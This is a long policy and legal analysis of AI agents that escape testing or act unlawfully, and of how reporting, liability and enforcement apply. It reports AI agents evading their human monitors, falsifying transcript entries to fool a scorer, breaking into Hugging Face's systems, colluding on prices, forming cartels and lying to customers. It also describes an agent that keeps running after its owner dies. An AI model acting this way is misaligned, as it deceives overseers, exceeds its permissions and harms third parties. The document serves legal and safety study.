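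The American deception test comes closest to applying. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the agents on DseWiki shared tips on hiding their behaviour from human monitors, and the evaluation they were taking was apparently not designed to provoke deception. California could argue that a model willing to evade its monitors for a better score might also evade them for a more harmful purpose. SB 53 lists evading a developer's control as one way a catastrophe could happen. But it still requires a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and sharing answers about official statistics falls far short of that.

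OpenAI nevertheless reported the wiki to the European Commission. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September but would not say when it received the report. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, so a company risks little by reporting a doubtful case. OpenAI may therefore have reported the wiki without thinking the law required it to.

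A break-in affects the European reporting duty more than the American one. OpenAI's staff linked their agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, so a five-day European deadline would have run out on 25 July. SB 53 would still require a report only if there had been death, injury or a much higher risk of catastrophe. The agents had falsified some transcript entries, which might count as deceiving their developer, but OpenAI could argue that they were trying to fool an automatic scorer.

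### Does the EU's research exemption cover internal tests?

OpenAI's agents escaped during research and testing, which may put them outside the AI Act. Article 2(8), reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they are placed on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Punto Informatico reports that some lawyers conclude the Act does not apply to models still in testing.

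A Commission official told the press that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This would be a sensible policy, but it is hard to find in the text of the Act. The Act defines placing a model on the market as first supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and a developer does not supply an agent to a customer when the agent escapes.

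One of the European Commission's better arguments rests on *Recital 115*, which calls for a report when the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident. A developer's lawyers could answer that a recital helps to interpret an article but cannot override it, and that "development" may mean further work on a model already on sale.

The exemption also covers only work done before a model goes on sale. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack involved two models, one of them an internal prototype. If the other was already on sale in the EU, the exemption, as worded, would not cover tests of it. The Commission would then have a strong case over that model and a weaker one over the prototype.

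According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That approach would focus on what the companies did before the tests, so the Commission would not have to prove that anyone suffered serious harm.

No court has settled how broad the exemption is. A broad exemption would leave new models outside the reporting duty while developers test what the models can do with safeguards switched off. Developers would still have to report only incidents that caused serious harm, not every odd test result, if the exemption were narrow.

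### What the authorities did

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can demand information from a developer and evaluate a model itself. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its power to fine these developers began only on 2 August 2026, after the wiki and Hugging Face episodes ended, so the companies might also argue that they can't be fined for those episodes.

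On 30 July a second developer, Anthropic, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* attributes the escapes to a testing partner's configuration error, which gave the models real internet access. The earliest incident happened in April, according to The Next Web's *UK regulator says it is watching rogue AI agents*, so at least three months passed before the public heard of it.

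In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring. On 6 November it asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen explained the second round by saying that the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture because companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

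The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

Britain did less. The Next Web reports that one British regulator, which it does not name, said it was monitoring developments. On 30 October four British regulators, including the FCA, issued a joint statement on personal AI agents. It said that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it, according to Legal 500.

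In the United States, members of Congress questioned OpenAI but had little power to compel answers. On 10 August a group led by Casar sent the company 23 questions and asked for answers by 24 August. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one question was whether a model had left instructions to help the next model escape its constraints. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* reports that 19 members also asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to schedule hearings with the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic.

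OpenAI and Anthropic both replied with some information, but *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, says that neither was as transparent as the members had asked. Two days later, the wiki became public. Representative Pat Ryan then said that he and Casar had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, but it had refused to answer. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. That is hard to judge without knowing when the Commission received its report.

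Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who leads a Senate subcommittee, opened his own investigation in September. Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* quotes OpenAI as answering that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. That report covered the Hugging Face incident, but Hawley had also asked about other cases.

California had more power to get answers. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this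 is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

"Losing control" could mean anything from an unwanted file upload to a break-in, so the number of incidents alone does not show how dangerous they were. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports Bonta's complaint that OpenAI had failed to give details of dozens of them. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

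The suit accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. Neither claim requires a reportable incident under SB 53. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI reported any of the 80 cases under SB 53, because the law exempts the reports from public-records requests. From 2027 the state will publish only anonymised, combined figures.

### Is the lack of a standard a good excuse?

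OpenAI said it had not disclosed the wiki activity earlier because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported (*OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, The Business Times). OpenAI also argued that no industry-wide framework set explicit standards for what developers should disclose.

The last point is largely correct. The legal definitions focus on serious harm and catastrophe, so they give a developer little guidance on an agent that breaks its limits but does only minor damage. Without a common standard, a company that discloses every case may also look less safe than a rival that discloses none.

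But OpenAI did not need a standard to write to the wiki's moderator. Its critics also say the missing standard should be a legal one. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events. He wants legislators to expand them so that the public learns of the next incident, no matter which company causes it. Hugging Face's chief executive has also called for mandatory reporting of attacks by agents, The Next Web reports.

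On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six cases. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff then decide whether the company should disclose it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. More complex cases have no fixed deadline.

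The framework is broader than the laws in one respect, because it also covers cases that cause no serious harm. The six reports included agents using websites or software repositories to communicate, much like those on DseWiki. But the track without a deadline includes cases in which OpenAI may need to notify someone outside the company, so the owner of a website filled with an agent's messages could wait longest to be told. Complex investigations take time, but the EU code allows for this by accepting an incomplete first report and requiring updates.

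OpenAI also decides what to publish. One of the six cases dated from October 2025 and was disclosed eleven months later. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, and to propose ways to report incidents to the US government.

### The bills in Congress

Several bills would create federal reporting or disclosure rules, but none is known to have become law.

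| Proposal | What it would do | Last known status |
|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Development Act | Create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents and a framework for testing models before release | Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July |
| House version of the 2027 defence bill | Create a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with protection for whistleblowers | The House passed it in July by 216 votes to 212 |
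| Bill by Senators Coons, Britt, Schatz and Lankford | Require certain AI companies to make disclosures, enforced by the FTC | Its sponsors announced it on 24 September |

Lau and colleagues describe the Warner and defence proposals, and Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026) describes the third. Only the third would clearly put a compulsory duty on private AI companies. It has sponsors from both parties, which may help, but any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

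A bill would need a different trigger from SB 53's to cover a case like DseWiki. It could require a report whenever an agent takes an unauthorised action on someone else's system, whether or not anyone can measure the damage. Regulators would receive many minor reports, but developers could send those in monthly batches and report break-ins immediately. The bill could also require developers to warn the system's owner, which would help whoever has to clean up.

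### What if the developer does not notice?

Under SB 53, the reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident. Under the RAISE Act, it begins when the developer determines or reasonably believes that an incident occurred, and under the EU code, when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement.

Suppose all three had been in force and had covered DseWiki, and that OpenAI became aware on 21 June, when its employees first visited the site. New York's deadline would have been 24 June, 31 days after the agents' first edit. California's would have been 6 July, 43 days after it. The stricter law would have required a report 12 days sooner, but the agents had already been posting for 28 days before either reporting period began. Even under California's deadline, an official would have received a report 60 days before the public learned of the wiki.

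It is also unclear whose knowledge counts. OpenAI's on-call staff found the agents' message board on 27 June but did not grasp its significance. If a company counts as aware only once senior staff understand what happened, poor internal communication gives it more time to report. New York's "reasonable belief" test reduces this problem, but a regulator would need the company's internal records to prove what its staff believed.

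The EU depends on developers somewhat less than the American states do. Its code requires developers to look for incidents in media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easier for outsiders to report them. The Commission can ask questions without waiting for a report, as it did in October. Its panel of independent scientists can also send the AI Office a formal alert, which may include information the panel gathered itself, according to *Article 90, EU AI Act*. These measures would not have revealed the agents on DseWiki in June, when nobody had yet written about them, but they could help once volunteers such as Swarmchasers publish a trace.

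California and New York both let the public report incidents. California's emergency office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. A member of the public who files a report must also explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. DseWiki's moderator thought the pages were spam, so would have had no reason to file one.

SB 53 also protects employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Their reports could expose a company that knows about an incident and stays silent. The protection would be less useful in a case like the wiki, which probably involved neither such a danger nor a violation, and it cannot help when nobody inside the company has noticed the agent.

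These rules are weakest when a hidden operator runs the agent on an open-weight model. The developer may never learn what the agent did, and neither American law requires the operator to report it. The FCA's plan would cover an operator that is a regulated financial firm, but not a person trading from home.

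## Who is responsible when no person ordered the act?

Once an authority knows what an agent did, it still has to decide who should pay for the damage or face a penalty. In many areas of law, the answer depends on what a person intended, agreed to or knew. Suppose a trader tells an agent to make as much money as possible and then goes on holiday. Without being asked to, the agent places fake orders on an exchange, agrees on prices with a rival's agent and logs in to another company's computer with a stolen password.

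| Area of US law | What somebody usually has to prove | The difficulty if the agent chose the conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Market manipulation | A trader meant to mislead the market or, for some claims, was reckless | Perhaps no person meant to |
| Price fixing | Competitors made an agreement | Prices may be high although no people agreed on anything |
| Computer crime | Somebody knowingly or intentionally entered a system without permission | The operator may have known nothing about it |

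### Intent in market manipulation

Spoofing means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades, so that other traders see demand that isn't there. Honest traders also cancel orders often, because prices move. Two traders can therefore send the same orders, and only the one who planned to cancel has broken the law. Investigators usually prove intent from messages, testimony or a long pattern of trades.

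An agent's owner may have intended only to make money. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) points out that scienter, the guilty state of mind that many fraud and manipulation claims require, is harder to analyse when no individual formed the intent. Recklessness is enough for some of these claims, so an owner who knew that an agent had spoofed last month and left it running could be liable. Liability is harder to establish for the first incident. This is less of a problem in the European Union and Britain, where regulators can fine a firm for much market manipulation because of its effect on prices, without proving intent.

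Criminal cases are the hardest. In *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, Peterson and Nolette (2025) argue that prosecutors and courts may struggle to find either people or companies culpable. A company normally has a guilty mind only if somebody who works for it does.

The evidence that agents manipulate markets without instructions comes from simulations, and it varies with the type of agent. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulated trader whose only goal was profit and that discovered spoofing by trial and error. Such a program learns only which actions have been profitable, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what traders may and may not do.

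*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gave two language models lawful tasks in a simulated market. Claude Haiku 5.5 traded in 1,440 sessions and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 240. In each session, the model received the current orders and sent its own once a minute for 12 minutes. Its task was either to buy 40 lots cheaply or to act as a market maker, offering to buy and sell at the same time. Software checked for three patterns that resemble spoofing and for self-matches, which are trades where one account is both buyer and seller.

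All the alerts were for self-matches by market makers, and none were for spoofing. When nothing blocked self-matches, Sonnet made them in 10 of 30 sessions. With a one-sentence reminder about conduct in its instructions, it made them in 2 of 30. Haiku made them in 3 of 240. In a separate test, Sonnet refused to design a spoofing strategy in all 240 rounds, though Nandi and colleagues caution that this result covers one model and one prompt.

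The self-matches show why intent matters. A trader who trades with themselves to fake activity commits a wash trade, which is illegal. In the simulation, a model's new order matched one it had placed earlier, which looks more like carelessness. A regulator who saw only the completed trades could not easily tell the difference, and the model's owner might not know either.

Agents did something closer to fraud in *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee trade in which two roasting companies had revenue targets. When GPT-6 Astra ran both companies, each sold the other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 per kg, about 60 times the market price. Each company could then report $30,000 of revenue, although neither was better off. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused the same kind of offer because the revenue would have "no real economic substance". Kimi K3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted in most of their three runs.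 Setting a revenue target is legal, and a manager who set one like this for a real company might never learn how the agents had met it.

### Agreement in price fixing

US law forbids competitors to agree on prices. Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that establishing a violation requires proof of a "meeting of the minds". Two petrol stations that watch each other's signs and both keep prices high do not break this rule if they have no understanding with each other.

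*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether AI agents would collude on prices without being told to. Two agents running GPT-4 set prices for two competing companies over 300 rounds. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a program, and the agents could not communicate. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit.

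The simulated customers followed a formula. If the companies charge p₁ and p₂ dollars, the first one sells

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

units. The final 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. Each unit costs $1 to make, so the first company's profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. (Some runs multiplied all prices and costs by 3.2 or 10, which doesn't change the economics.) The formula gives these approximate profits per round:

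| Prices | First company's profit | Second company's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47, the competitive price | $22 | $22 |
| Both charge $1.92, the price a monopolist owning both would choose | $34 | $34 |
| The first charges $1.60 and the second $1.92 | $41 | $17 |

A company that undercuts a high price gains $7 in the first round. But if its competitor responds and both prices fall to $1.47, the company earns $12 less in every later round than it did before the cut. A company that expects retaliation therefore has a good reason to keep its price high, even if nobody has promised anything.

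Fish and colleagues ran their experiment with AI pricing agents 21 times under each of two sets of instructions, and prices ended above the competitive level under both. Prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly level, when the instructions stressed profit than when they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. An owner could easily write the profit-focused instructions without thinking about competition law.

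Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents set high prices. The agents wrote plans for themselves after each round. The researchers went back to early rounds, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and reran the simulation. The agent then charged substantially more, so written concern about a price war was one cause of the high prices.

The main data are from 2023 and 2024, but Fish and colleagues found the same pattern with the newer GPT-5.2. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) found more variation in its simulated markets, where reasoning models charged much more than human sellers and models without reasoning charged low prices. Fish and colleagues had asked the older GPT-4 to explain its reasoning before setting each price, which may account for part of the difference. A company probably cannot know how its agent will set prices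 without testing it.

There is much less evidence from real markets. Fish and colleagues cite research showing that companies that adopted AI pricing raised their markups faster than others. Collusion could explain that, but so could software that better estimates what customers will pay. Fortune (2025) reports that researchers at the Wharton School and Hong Kong University of Science and Technology found trading bots colluding for profit in financial markets, but those markets were also simulated.

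### When the agents can write to each other

Agents that can communicate sometimes form an open cartel. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes an experiment by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in business tasks. Twenty models each ran a simulated vending machine for a simulated year, starting with $500. They were told to maximise profit and were neither encouraged to commit misconduct nor forbidden from it. In some runs, four agents shared a market and could email one another.

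Three agents formed a cartel and named it the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one of them found another selling below the agreed prices. Agents also lied to customers, for example by inventing company policies that ruled out refunds. Each agent paid $2 a day plus a charge for the text it processed, and some began ignoring refund requests without reading them.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reproduces an email from another vending simulation, in which Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to Gemini 3 Pro that they charge $2.50 for ordinary snacks and $3.00 for water. In a test reported in August by Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. These cartels were unstable, which helps customers, but a price-fixing agreement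 is illegal even if a party later breaks it.

If one human manager had sent that email to another, it would be excellent evidence of an attempt to fix prices. Soltes says the agents' reasoning logs can also resemble a guilty mind, and he regards the misconduct as deliberate. But Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, warn that an AI's explanation of its reasoning may not match how it reached the decision. Fish and colleagues' experiment partly supports Soltes, because changing what an agent wrote changed the price it charged. A log may therefore be useful evidence of why an agent acted, but not of what the agent's owner wanted.

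When no person ordered an AI agent's act, a court could still hold the company responsible by treating the agent like an employee. In 1972, a US appeals court upheld Hilton Hotels' conviction for an antitrust offence that a purchasing agent had committed against the company's instructions. By the same reasoning, a company could perhaps be guilty when its program acts against instructions. But the Hilton employee could form an intention, and a court would have to decide whether a program can.

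Competitors may also share a single pricing system. In the RealPage litigation, renters and the US government accused landlords of fixing rents by handing pricing decisions to the same company's software. According to *Operational Agency*, a court in 2023 let the claims about ordinary apartments go ahead but dismissed those about student housing. Unlike two shops whose separate agents learn to avoid a price war, the landlords had at least chosen the same supplier and given it their data.

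US prosecutors do not accept ignorance as an excuse. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the Department of Justice as saying that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A columnist in Mint, however, worries that the legal doctrine covering colluding agents may reach too far. If high prices alone proved an agreement, a shopkeeper who had asked an agent only for a good profit could be liable for a cartel with a competitor they had never contacted.

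### Permission in computer crime

An agent may need permission from both its user and the owner of the system it enters. National Law Review describes a case in which a user let an agent into their password-protected account on a shopping site, and the court found that the agent also needed the site operator's authorisation. A user could easily assume their own password was enough.

An escaped agent has neither kind of permission, but its developer may not know that it has entered anything. OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face break-in until nine days afterwards. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. The case tests whether OpenAI is liable even though it did not know about the break-in when it happened.

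Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the nonprofit LASST's claim under California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes somebody or something else to do so. LASST also relies on California Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since 1 January 2026, which prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from defending themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes LASST's position that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents."

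Section 1714.46 removes one defense, but LASST must still prove the rest of its case, including what OpenAI knew. OpenAI can say that nobody there knew about the break-in until it was over, while LASST can point to the warnings from the preceding weeks, after which staff let the tests resume. Those warnings are good evidence that OpenAI knew its agents could get out, but weaker evidence that it knew they would enter somebody else's computers.

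LASST's other difficulty is that its own systems were not hacked. The computer crime law gives the owner of the affected system a right to sue, but Hugging Face has not used it. Its chief executive said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing, according to Playtech.ro's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. LASST is therefore suing under California's unfair-competition law, which requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. It says the incident forced it to divert resources to educating regulators and the public. A 2023 California Supreme Court ruling lends that argument some support, because it let a doctors' association bring such a claim over the time its staff had spent responding to an insurer's policy.

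LASST wants a court to order OpenAI to stop its agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to change its development practices, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". The court is not known to have ruled on any part of it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, avoids the problem of standing because the attorney general can sue on the public's behalf.

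### Does existing law already cover this?

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the FCA and the British regulators for competition, data protection and communications. Its *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), published on 31 March, states that existing British rules apply to agents and that an agent's autonomy does not diminish an organisation's responsibility for obeying the law. The paper is not a statement of policy. But according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), the four regulators repeated the point in their joint statement of 30 October and added that they "will not hesitate" to act.

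There is a strong case for holding the company responsible. An agent has no licence to lose and usually no money of its own, so a duty that moved from the company to the agent would be unenforceable. The company also chose to use the agent and keeps the profits. If autonomy were an excuse, companies would have a reason to supervise their agents less. Many regulatory duties also do not depend on intent. The FCA's Consumer Duty, for example, requires financial firms to deliver good outcomes for customers. If an agent sells a thousand pensioners an unsuitable product, the FCA can act against the firm without proving that anyone intended it.

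Britain's senior managers regime also attaches responsibility to individuals. It requires financial firms to name the people who answer for each part of the business, so a firm can put each AI agent under one of them. Reed and colleagues quote the FCA's Mills Review on a potential gap between an AI's decisions and the regulator's ability to identify a responsible party. Putting each agent under a named person would help with this problem.

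Joseph Hall (2026), a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, argues that US securities law often assumes an identifiable person who made a decision, formed an intent and remained in control. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) quotes him calling agentic AI "a direct collision" with a system that depends on finding out who decided what, and why. Hall wants Congress to act promptly instead of leaving regulators to proceed by trial and error, as they did with cryptocurrency.

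Hall and the British regulators are mostly discussing different rules. The regulators are right about duties that an organisation owes whatever its state of mind, and Hall is right about offences that require intent. The British position also covers organisations better than individuals, because a person who connects an agent to a Robinhood account is not a regulated firm and has no senior managers.

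Even a regulated firm may have a reasonable defence. Reed and colleagues point out that the user sets an agent's goal while the agent chooses how to reach it, and that legal responsibility for human agents or faulty machines normally depends on whether the risk was foreseeable and what precautions the user took. The firm may also never hear about weaknesses in the model that the developer knows about, and the developer does not know how the firm will use the model.

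### Which agent did it?

A court that looked for intent or knowledge in the agents themselves would first have to decide how many agents there were. In Arbel and colleagues' story about a home internet connection, an agent makes seventeen copies of itself. The original and its copies could count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as eighteen, because each has its own task and memory.

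The number of copies involved affects the verdict. If one copy learns that a network belongs to a defence contractor and another connects to it, neither has knowingly entered the contractor's network, though together they have. US courts have faced this problem with large companies and have sometimes combined what several employees knew. But employees can still be questioned a year later, while the small agents in the story were gone before the FBI arrived.

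Identifying the company that ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face does not require counting the agents. Counting would matter if the law penalised agents directly, as Arbel and colleagues want, but penalising them would be premature for most agents today because they have no property a court could take.

### Four ways to assign liability

Legislators could make liability depend less on what a person knew or intended. The simplest way is strict liability, under which whoever runs an agent pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. Another is a duty to supervise, under which they pay only if they failed to take reasonable precautions. A third is to make a registered company liable for its agents, as Arbel and colleagues propose with their A-corps.

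In a hypothetical case, an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing $50,000 of damage, so the expected damage is $1,000 a year. Supervision costs $400 a year and halves the risk, which prevents $500 of expected damage a year.

| Rule | Will the owner pay for supervision? | Who bears the damage that still happens? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Yes, since it saves the owner $500 | The owner |
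| Duty to supervise | Yes, since a court would consider it reasonable | The victim |
| Liability of a registered company that owns only $10,000 | No, since it saves the company only $100 | The company pays $10,000 and the victim bears $40,000 |

The company in the last row can never lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to be careful. A law could fix this by requiring enough capital or insurance. Arbel and colleagues would also let courts hold human owners responsible when they could reasonably have prevented the harm. A weakness that is harder to fix is that an agent can break into a computer without showing its A-corp's token, so the victim might be unable to link the break-in to the company.

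Vicarious liability is a fourth option, modelled on an employer's responsibility for its employees. The law firm Jones Walker describes a proposal by Gervais and Nay to attribute an agent's conduct to the people or institutions behind it, whether developer, deployer, integrator or user. Employers are generally not liable when an employee goes off on business of their own, and the owner of an escaped agent might use the same defence. OpenAI would find that hard to argue, because its agents broke into Hugging Face to get better results on a test that OpenAI had given them. They were still working on their assigned task, although in a way nobody wanted.

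The main objection to strict liability is that it can punish someone who could not have prevented the harm. A florist whose ordering agent goes wrong because of a flaw in the model has little chance of finding that flaw beforehand. Reed and colleagues suggest keeping the user primarily responsible but giving developers and other suppliers a share of the responsibility that reflects what they knew and could control. The florist's customers would then know whom to sue, and the florist could recover some of the money from the developer.

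A duty to supervise is fairer to careful owners, but somebody must define reasonable supervision. Soltes notes that using an agent loses much of its benefit if a manager has to approve every decision. Kolt (2026) doubts that monitoring can keep up with agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret.

Some precautions, however, are automatic and take little effort. In *TradeGauntlet*, a check on each order before it reached the market stopped every self-match. The full set of checks reduced Sonnet's completed two-way trading by about 15%, mostly because of limits unrelated to self-matches. The reminder about conduct helped Sonnet with no measurable downside, but it made Haiku trade less with no detectable benefit, so a firm has to test precautions on the model it uses. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026)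 proposes requiring certification before agents make market decisions. In its pricing experiments, agents whose instructions included Wikipedia's definition of a cartel charged $1.474 on average, almost exactly the competitive price. A company that skipped such a simple step would struggle to argue that its precautions were reasonable.

Strict liability seems the best rule when an agent enters a stranger's computer, because the victim never agreed to deal with the agent, can do little to make it safer and cannot see the records that would show carelessness. The victim could recover the cost of repairs from the operator without proving what anyone knew. A duty to supervise is better suited to trading and pricing, where the conduct at issue is often lawful and strict liability would make operators pay for every high price. Neither rule helps a victim who cannot find the operator. Prosecutors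 could reserve criminal charges for people who meant to cause harm or who left an agent running after a clear warning.

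## Which enforcement gaps would appear first?

A rule about who should pay is useful only if an authority can see a case through. The authority has to notice what happened, identify who is behind the agent, establish that a court has jurisdiction over that person, prove the case, serve the court papers, freeze the money and stop the agent. A hypothetical example shows where this process could fail.

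An AI agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet buys two million units of a little-known token for $20,000. It then posts from 30 social media accounts that a large retailer is about to accept the token. The price triples within hours, and the agent sells everything through a decentralised exchange for $50,000 in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one dollar. The retailer denies the story, the price collapses and about 400 buyers lose money.

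In the United States, the CFTC could take the case if the token counts as a commodity, because the law forbids intentional or reckless deception in commodity sales. If the token counts as a security, the SEC would act instead.

| Stage | Who would act | With what power |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | CFTC | Tips from the public and the blockchain's record of trades |
| Attribution | CFTC | Subpoenas to the social network, cloud company, model provider and exchanges |
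| Jurisdiction | Federal court | Authority over defendants with enough connection to the United States |
| Proof | CFTC, or the Department of Justice in a criminal case | Evidence of deception, and of intent or recklessness |
| Serving papers | CFTC | Personal delivery, or another method the court allows |
| Freezing assets | Federal court, or the Treasury if a foreign person is involved | Freezing order or sanctions |
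| Stopping the agent | Federal court, or the companies that supply the agent | Injunction, or closing an account |

### A hidden operator

Suppose a man living abroad told the agent to spread the rumour. The buyers would probably complain within days, and the CFTC could start investigating without knowing that an AI was involved. But small tokens often collapse, and a $30,000 profit may not justify a long investigation.

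Identifying the operator would take the longest. The social network's records lead to a rented server, but the cloud company may know its customer only by a cryptocurrency wallet. Qu and colleagues point out that some companies already sell cloud computing and access to AI models for cryptocurrency. Investigators may then have to wait until the operator moves the profits to an exchange that checks identities.

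Patient tracing can link an online service to the person running it. Bitcoin Fog was a mixer, a service that pools many people's coins to hide where they came from. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction of its operator, Roman Sterlingov, and found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough. But Bitcoin Fog had been running for about ten years when police arrested him in 2021.

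If investigators find a foreign operator's instructions to the agent, proving the case becomes easier than enforcing the law against him. A US court could claim jurisdiction because he deceived American buyers, and could allow the CFTC to serve him by email. But his own country might still refuse to hand over him or his money.

A court can issue a freezing order before the operator hears about the case, and an exchange would comply, but the order cannot lock a private wallet because anyone with the key can still move the coins. The company that issues a stablecoin can usually block coins at a particular address, but it has to act before the operator swaps them for a cryptocurrency with no issuer, such as ether. The cloud company can shut down the server running the agent, but the operator can rent another one the same day.

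### An escaped agent

Now suppose a small American trading firm runs the agent. The firm let it trade with $20,000 but forbade it to post anything, and the agent posted anyway.

The firm is in the best position to notice, but its staff may see only an unusually good day of trading. Once the CFTC starts asking questions, most of the other stages are simple because the firm rents the server in its own name, has an office where the CFTC can deliver papers, and keeps a copy of the wallet's key. The firm also wants the agent stopped and can stop it in minutes.

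The CFTC would have difficulty proving its case because nobody at the firm meant to deceive anyone, so it would have to show recklessness. The firm might well agree to give back the $30,000, but a penalty would be doubtful.

### An orphaned agent

In the last version, a woman in Ohio set up the agent two years ago to grow her savings, and she died in the spring. The agent pays $300 a month for its server and model. With $50,000, it can pay these bills for almost 14 years.

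The CFTC would learn her name from its subpoenas. It could then contact the executor of her estate or, if there is none, ask a probate court to appoint one. The executor could agree to shut the agent down and hand over any money the executor can access. But if nobody has the wallet's key, the heirs would own the money in it without being able to spend it.

It is unclear whether the estate owes the buyers anything. The owner died before the agent posted the rumour, and her executor may never have heard of the agent. There is no known ruling on whether an estate is liable for what an agent does after its owner's death.

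Stopping this agent would be easier than suing over it. The cloud company can close the account, and there is no operator to open another, so the agent would stop running unless it had copied itself elsewhere. The stablecoins would stay in the wallet, where the buyers could see them but might never recover them.

### Suing a group without an address

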